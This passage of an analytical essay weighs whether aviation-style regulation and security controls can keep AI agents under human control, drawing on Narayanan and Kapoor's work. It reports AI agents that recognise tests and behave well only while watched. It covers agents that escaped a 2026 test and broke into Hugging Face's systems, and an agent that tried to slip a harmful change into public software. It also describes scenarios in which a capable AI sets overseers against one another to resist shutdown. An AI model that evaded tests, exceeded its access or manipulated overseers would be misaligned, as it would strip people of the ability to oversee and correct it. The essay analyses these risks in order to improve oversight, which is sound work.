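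Known failure modes are the hardest condition for AI to meet. Barrett and colleagues note that traditional hazard analysis has worked best on systems whose failures engineers could trace to broken parts. Most of those systems behaved predictably, did not learn or develop new abilities, and had goals that people programmed explicitly. AI systems may differ in all these respects.

### What regulators try to preserve

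The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is trying to bring AI into aircraft while keeping these conditions. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or team up with them, and leaves more independent systems for later.

In its guidance, EASA keeps the task bounded by asking developers to define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as the range of weather or the types of runway, and to monitor whether it stays within them. The guidance keeps change slow by covering only models that developers train and freeze before approval. A model that kept learning in flight would soon differ from the one the agency had assessed. EASA also wants systems to record enough data for investigators to reconstruct what happened, and it keeps the power to refuse approval.

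EASA cannot ensure in the same way that a machine-learning model's failure modes are known. Instead, it asks developers for evidence about how they chose the training data, trained the model and tested it. Requiring this evidence can make serious errors less likely, but pilots cannot learn from it which errors remain.

When a model is frozen, a known fault stays in service until the developer can get a correction approved. As a compromise, the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer submit a plan stating which changes it intends to make to its AI and how it will test them. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. For example, it might retrain a mammography system on images from a new make of X-ray machine. A change that went beyond the plan, such as using the system to look for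 a different disease, would normally need a new application.

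## Whether these methods work for AI that pursues goals

A mammography system can only mark areas on an image, whereas an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, including steps that nobody considered when setting it up. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can still control AI much as they controlled earlier machines. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, and as a tool that people can control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

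### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think the question of whether people can control AI should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence far beyond that of people, which is the focus of many warnings about AI. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another tool, so better AI also makes people more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI acting alone with people who use AI, and they expect those people to keep up in most kinds of work.

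They accept that speed makes some tasks an exception. In chess, a player with a computer can hardly do better than copy its moves. But they think few important tasks are like chess. Election results, for example, depend so much on chance that trained forecasters may already be near the limit of what can be predicted. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

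In the trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez reviewed, GPT-4 did better alone than doctors who could use it, which makes the comparison less reassuring. People can still control a system with better judgement than theirs, just as a patient can dismiss a surgeon. But they cannot rely on spotting its mistakes, so their control has to come from authority and from limits on what the system can do.

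### Limiting what AI can reach

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. They describe a chain of events in which greater capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on keeping it from gaining dangerous power.

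For example, better alignment might have made the agent that deleted PocketOS's database less likely to try, whereas an access token with narrower permissions would have made the attempt fail however capable the agent was.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard relying on alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI while it runs, as the opposite extreme from having a person approve every action. They expect that people who must approve everything will either approve by habit, as many Claude Code users may do, or lose business to a faster, less safe competitor. Many methods from engineering and computer security fall between these extremes. The table applies some of them to an imaginary agent that pays a company's bills.

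| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Auditing | Staff test the agent before using it and every few months afterwards |
| Monitoring | Software alerts a person to unusual payments |
| Circuit breaker | Payments stop when the day's total passes a limit |
| Fail-safe | If the agent malfunctions, bills wait in a queue |
| Least privilege | The agent can pay existing suppliers but cannot add new ones |
| Reversible actions | Staff can cancel any payment for 24 hours |
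| Escalation | The agent asks a person about bills it is unsure of |

They predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it, just as factory workers moved from manual labour to supervising machines. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) compares people who do this work to crane operators, who stay in control while the machine does the lifting.

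The comparison leaves out the problem that Bainbridge described, because a crane operator still acts all day, while someone who supervises an agent may mostly watch. Narayanan recognises part of this danger, warning in the keynote of a "dependence spiral" in which people use AI for tasks they have not mastered and then lose what little skill they had. Narayanan advises people to master a task before handing it to AI, but companies may not pay their staff to do so.

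### Whether poorly controlled AI will sell

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to do much to keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader in safety. Its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

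They also argue that companies give AI important work only after it has performed well on less important work. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

Markets do this job badly when customers cannot tell what caused a harm. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this happened with social media, where researchers still dispute how much damage recommendation algorithms do. They want regulation where markets fail in this way, as happened after deadly safety failures in mining, meatpacking and steamboat travel.

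Competition can also weaken control before a product reaches customers. Gardels quotes Stuart Russell as saying that people at AI companies say they do not know how to solve the control problem and are not really working on it, because they have to release the next version before their competitors do. If buyers reward new abilities immediately but punish poor control only after an accident, a company can gain from neglecting control for a long time.

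Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. Their market argument has little force in this field, since an army has no customers who can go elsewhere, and a government that fears losing a war may accept poor control in exchange for speed. Their own comparison with nuclear technology supports this. They argue that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations because a country with unsafe power stations mostly harms itself.

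### When a system can anticipate its supervisor

The main objection to treating AI like earlier machines is that an AI agent, unlike an autopilot, may be able to work out what its supervisors check and how they would respond. It could use this in choosing its next step, so its failures can be deliberate. A blocked airspeed probe gives the same false reading whether or not anyone is checking it.

If training rewards an AI agent for reaching a goal, and avoiding a check helps it get there, the training can also make it better at avoiding checks. Moody (2026), writing for Techdirt, objects to calling AI agents "rogue" because the word treats software as if it were human, but an agent can learn to avoid checks without resenting its supervisors or having any feelings.

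Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that AI systems can become aware of being tested. He said they were already adjusting their behaviour to what they believed the evaluator was looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

This weakens the benefit of having several safeguards. Suppose a company gives every new agent three tests, each of which misses 10% of dangerous agents. If the tests fail independently, only 0.1% of dangerous agents pass all three. Now suppose half of the dangerous agents can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. The share of dangerous agents that pass is:

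*q* + (1 − *q*)*m*ⁿ

Here *q* is the share of dangerous agents that can recognise tests, *m* is the share of the others that each test misses, and *n* is the number of tests. With *q* at 50%, *m* at 10% and three tests, about 50.05% of dangerous agents pass. A fourth test would lower that only to 50.005%. More tests of the same kind hardly help, so the company needs tests that agents cannot recognise.

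Learning from accidents also becomes harder. A leaking valve does not adapt to being repaired, but an agent that has lost one route to its goal may find another, so a fix for the last incident may not prevent the next.

A capable system might also influence the people who could stop it. Christiano said it could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. During an attempted shutdown, it could confuse people about whether the problem came from AI, the government or a technology company. Officials with the legal power to intervene might then hesitate.

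In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that leading AI models had shown some deceptive behaviour, but called deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They argued that better AI also helps people detect deception, that developers can examine a system's internal workings, and that defences outside the system work whether or not it is deceptive.

Their last point is the most convincing. Tests, monitoring and approval all depend on what people see an agent do, so an agent that can anticipate these checks is a serious problem. A spending limit does not depend on what people see, so an agent gains nothing from knowing about the limit unless it can get around it.

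But a capable agent may well look for a way around its safeguards. Engineers who protect a bridge from the wind do not face that problem, but people who protect computers have always had to deal with intelligent opponents. Computer security is therefore a closer precedent for AI control than aviation, and a less comforting one, since attackers regularly break into well-defended organisations.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But unlike an asteroid's path, the danger from AI depends partly on how companies will train it and what they will let it do, so research today cannot fully settle the question.

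### What two incidents in 2026 show

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to learn how OpenAI would grade them, according to an August investigation by the evaluator METR, summarised in MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent in one of its tests tried to get a harmful change into a public software project, and that a human reviewer stopped it.

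In both cases, people lost some control and then regained it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents reached the other company's network without anyone's knowledge, but their weights, the numbers that make up an AI model, stayed on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could therefore still switch the agents off. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion.

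People who trust established methods can point out that OpenAI had not used them. Its monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, were not running during the tests. If they had been, they would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty test environments and argues that security standards several years old could have prevented such failures. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, quotes the security professor Oli Buckley, who blamed the people who designed the test and deliberately relaxed some of its security controls.

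The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) argues that people should welcome such incidents because they reveal weaknesses while doing little damage. It compares the break-in to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's program that spread out of control to about 10% of the machines on the internet. Five weeks later, the United States announced an emergency response team, which started with four part-time workers. Building a wider network of such teams took until about 2005.

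The title uses Perrow's term, but the case fits his later definition poorly, because that definition requires people to be trying hard to be safe, and a company that runs such agents without its monitors is not.

People who doubt that established methods will be enough can point out that the agents broke in because it served their goal, whereas a stuck valve does not help a plant achieve anything. Escalation to a person also protects people only if the agent recognises a reason to ask. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who observed that the agents posted hundreds of thousands of messages to one another without ever asking OpenAI's staff whether they wanted this.

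The missing monitors might not have fully solved the problem either. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) says that Ryan Greenblatt, one of METR's investigators, found AI analysis of the incident often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Fortune takes this as a reason to doubt AI monitoring. That inference is uncertain, because AI that is poor at investigating what happened could still be good enough to notice that something is wrong, which is all a monitor has to do.

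Detection is a wider weakness. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that people's ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities, and that people cannot contain a loss of control they have not detected. The Institute for Security and Technology reached a similar conclusion after two 2025 exercises in which participants responded to an imaginary loss of control at a leading AI company.

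The Hugging Face break-in cannot settle this dispute, because both sides would expect trouble from capable agents that nobody was monitoring. An agent that defeated good controls while they were running would be much stronger evidence for the pessimists. The UK case is modest evidence for the optimists, since ordinary human review stopped a deliberate attempt. But one success does not show how often reviewers succeed, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

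### How Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their view

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test AI, before it is widely used. They also concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity.

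They still think companies would do more good by spending extra money on control than on alignment. They argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that controlling more capable agents remains an unsolved problem. They call for research into better methods, tools that make existing methods easy to use, and changes in how AI companies work so that staff use these tools. They also want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do. This would fix part of the problem with their market argument, because the break-in harmed a company that had not chosen to take the risk.

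Kapoor and Narayanan find some reassurance in how the incidents came to light, which they see as support for their view that AI's dangers grow gradually enough for society to respond. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely.

People can discover only the incidents that agents fail to hide, so the known cases will tend to involve agents that are bad at hiding. These cases do not show how many others went unnoticed. Still, society received at least one warning before a catastrophe, which supports the idea of a gradual loss of control more than a sudden one.

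In the July keynote, Narayanan said that his and Kapoor's wider framework holds unless there is some future discontinuity, such as AI that greatly speeds up its own improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August essay that found, based on early evidence from two case studies, that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Christiano expects AI to improve AI soon, so his disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is partly about whether the conditions for their argument will last.

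### The conditions for success at the frontier of AI

Five conditions made control easier in aviation, nuclear power and breast screening. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, only partly meets each one.

| Condition | Where AI can meet it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | An agent with one job and few tools | An agent that can write and run any software |
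| Slow change | Hospitals and other cautious users | Companies that keep developing more capable models |
| Known failure modes | Common mistakes in one well-tested use | Behaviour that depends on what the agent infers about its supervisors |
| Failures that people can survive and study | The incidents of 2026 | A takeover that people could not reverse |
| A regulator able to say no | The EU can restrict the sale of a model | No regulator has to approve a model before its developer tests it internally |

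People can partly choose whether the first condition holds. In the keynote, Narayanan said that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work and running automatically. A bank could automate high-stakes work with a narrow system, or let a general-purpose agent help an employee who makes the decisions.

Narayanan's reason is that agents have become more capable much faster than they have become reliable. Over about two years, the accuracy of leading companies' models rose dramatically, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that completes 70% of tasks could succeed every time on the same 70%, or it could fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. Only the first kind of agent has tasks it always completes, which a company can safely assign to it.

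Organizations with the most to lose from a mistake are the most likely to adopt AI slowly. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe Epic's software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, partly because it used records of whether doctors had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases. Failures like this make hospitals careful, but they do little to slow a company testing its own AI agents.

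People have been able to study the 2026 incidents in detail. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of the agents' work, but it needed the company's invitation, which aviation investigators do not need from an airline. The Foundation for American Innovation describes disclosure about frontier models as voluntary and at an early stage, and Thallam suggests that Congress could require companies to report incidents. Such a rule would need an agreed definition of loss of control. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* notes that policymakers still lack one, although the term already appears in California's Senate Bill 53.

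These shortcomings are most serious inside the companies that build frontier AI. A hospital can limit a system to one task, wait for evidence, or refuse to buy it. A developer runs its newest agents before anyone knows what they can do, and customers and regulators cannot refuse them until they go on sale.

### Slowing down to keep control

Calls to slow AI development became more prominent in 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan link one of them, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, to the concern that safety work is not keeping up with AI's capabilities. In their September essay, they recommend standards for how AI companies govern themselves as a key way to set the pace of development.

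Such standards could require companies to show that they can control their AI systems before going further, much as a manufacturer has to show that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. For example, a company might have to show that its monitors are running before it tests a new agent.

A stricter policy would limit who can have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation and reject it in their 2025 essay. Like Richards and colleagues, they worry that it would concentrate power in a few companies. They prefer resilience, which means acting now to improve society's ability to deal with unexpected developments. This often involves making powerful AI more widely available.

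They admitted that each policy could backfire. If AI is a normal technology, restricting it would worsen inequality and the concentration of power. If superintelligence is possible, spreading powerful AI widely could release a system that nobody can control. They therefore doubted that a compromise between the two policies would work, but thought that more transparency would help in either case.

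Standards for AI companies avoid part of this dilemma because they can require better control without anyone having to decide who may have the technology. They matter most during development and testing, when the 2026 break-in began and when customers cannot yet refuse a product.

Somebody would still have to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard. If each company judged its own safeguards, it would face the same pressure as the Boeing employees who certified their employer's aircraft. An outside body would need access to the companies' systems and the power to refuse approval. It would also need evidence that did not rely only on tests, since a model that recognised it was being tested could appear safer than it was.
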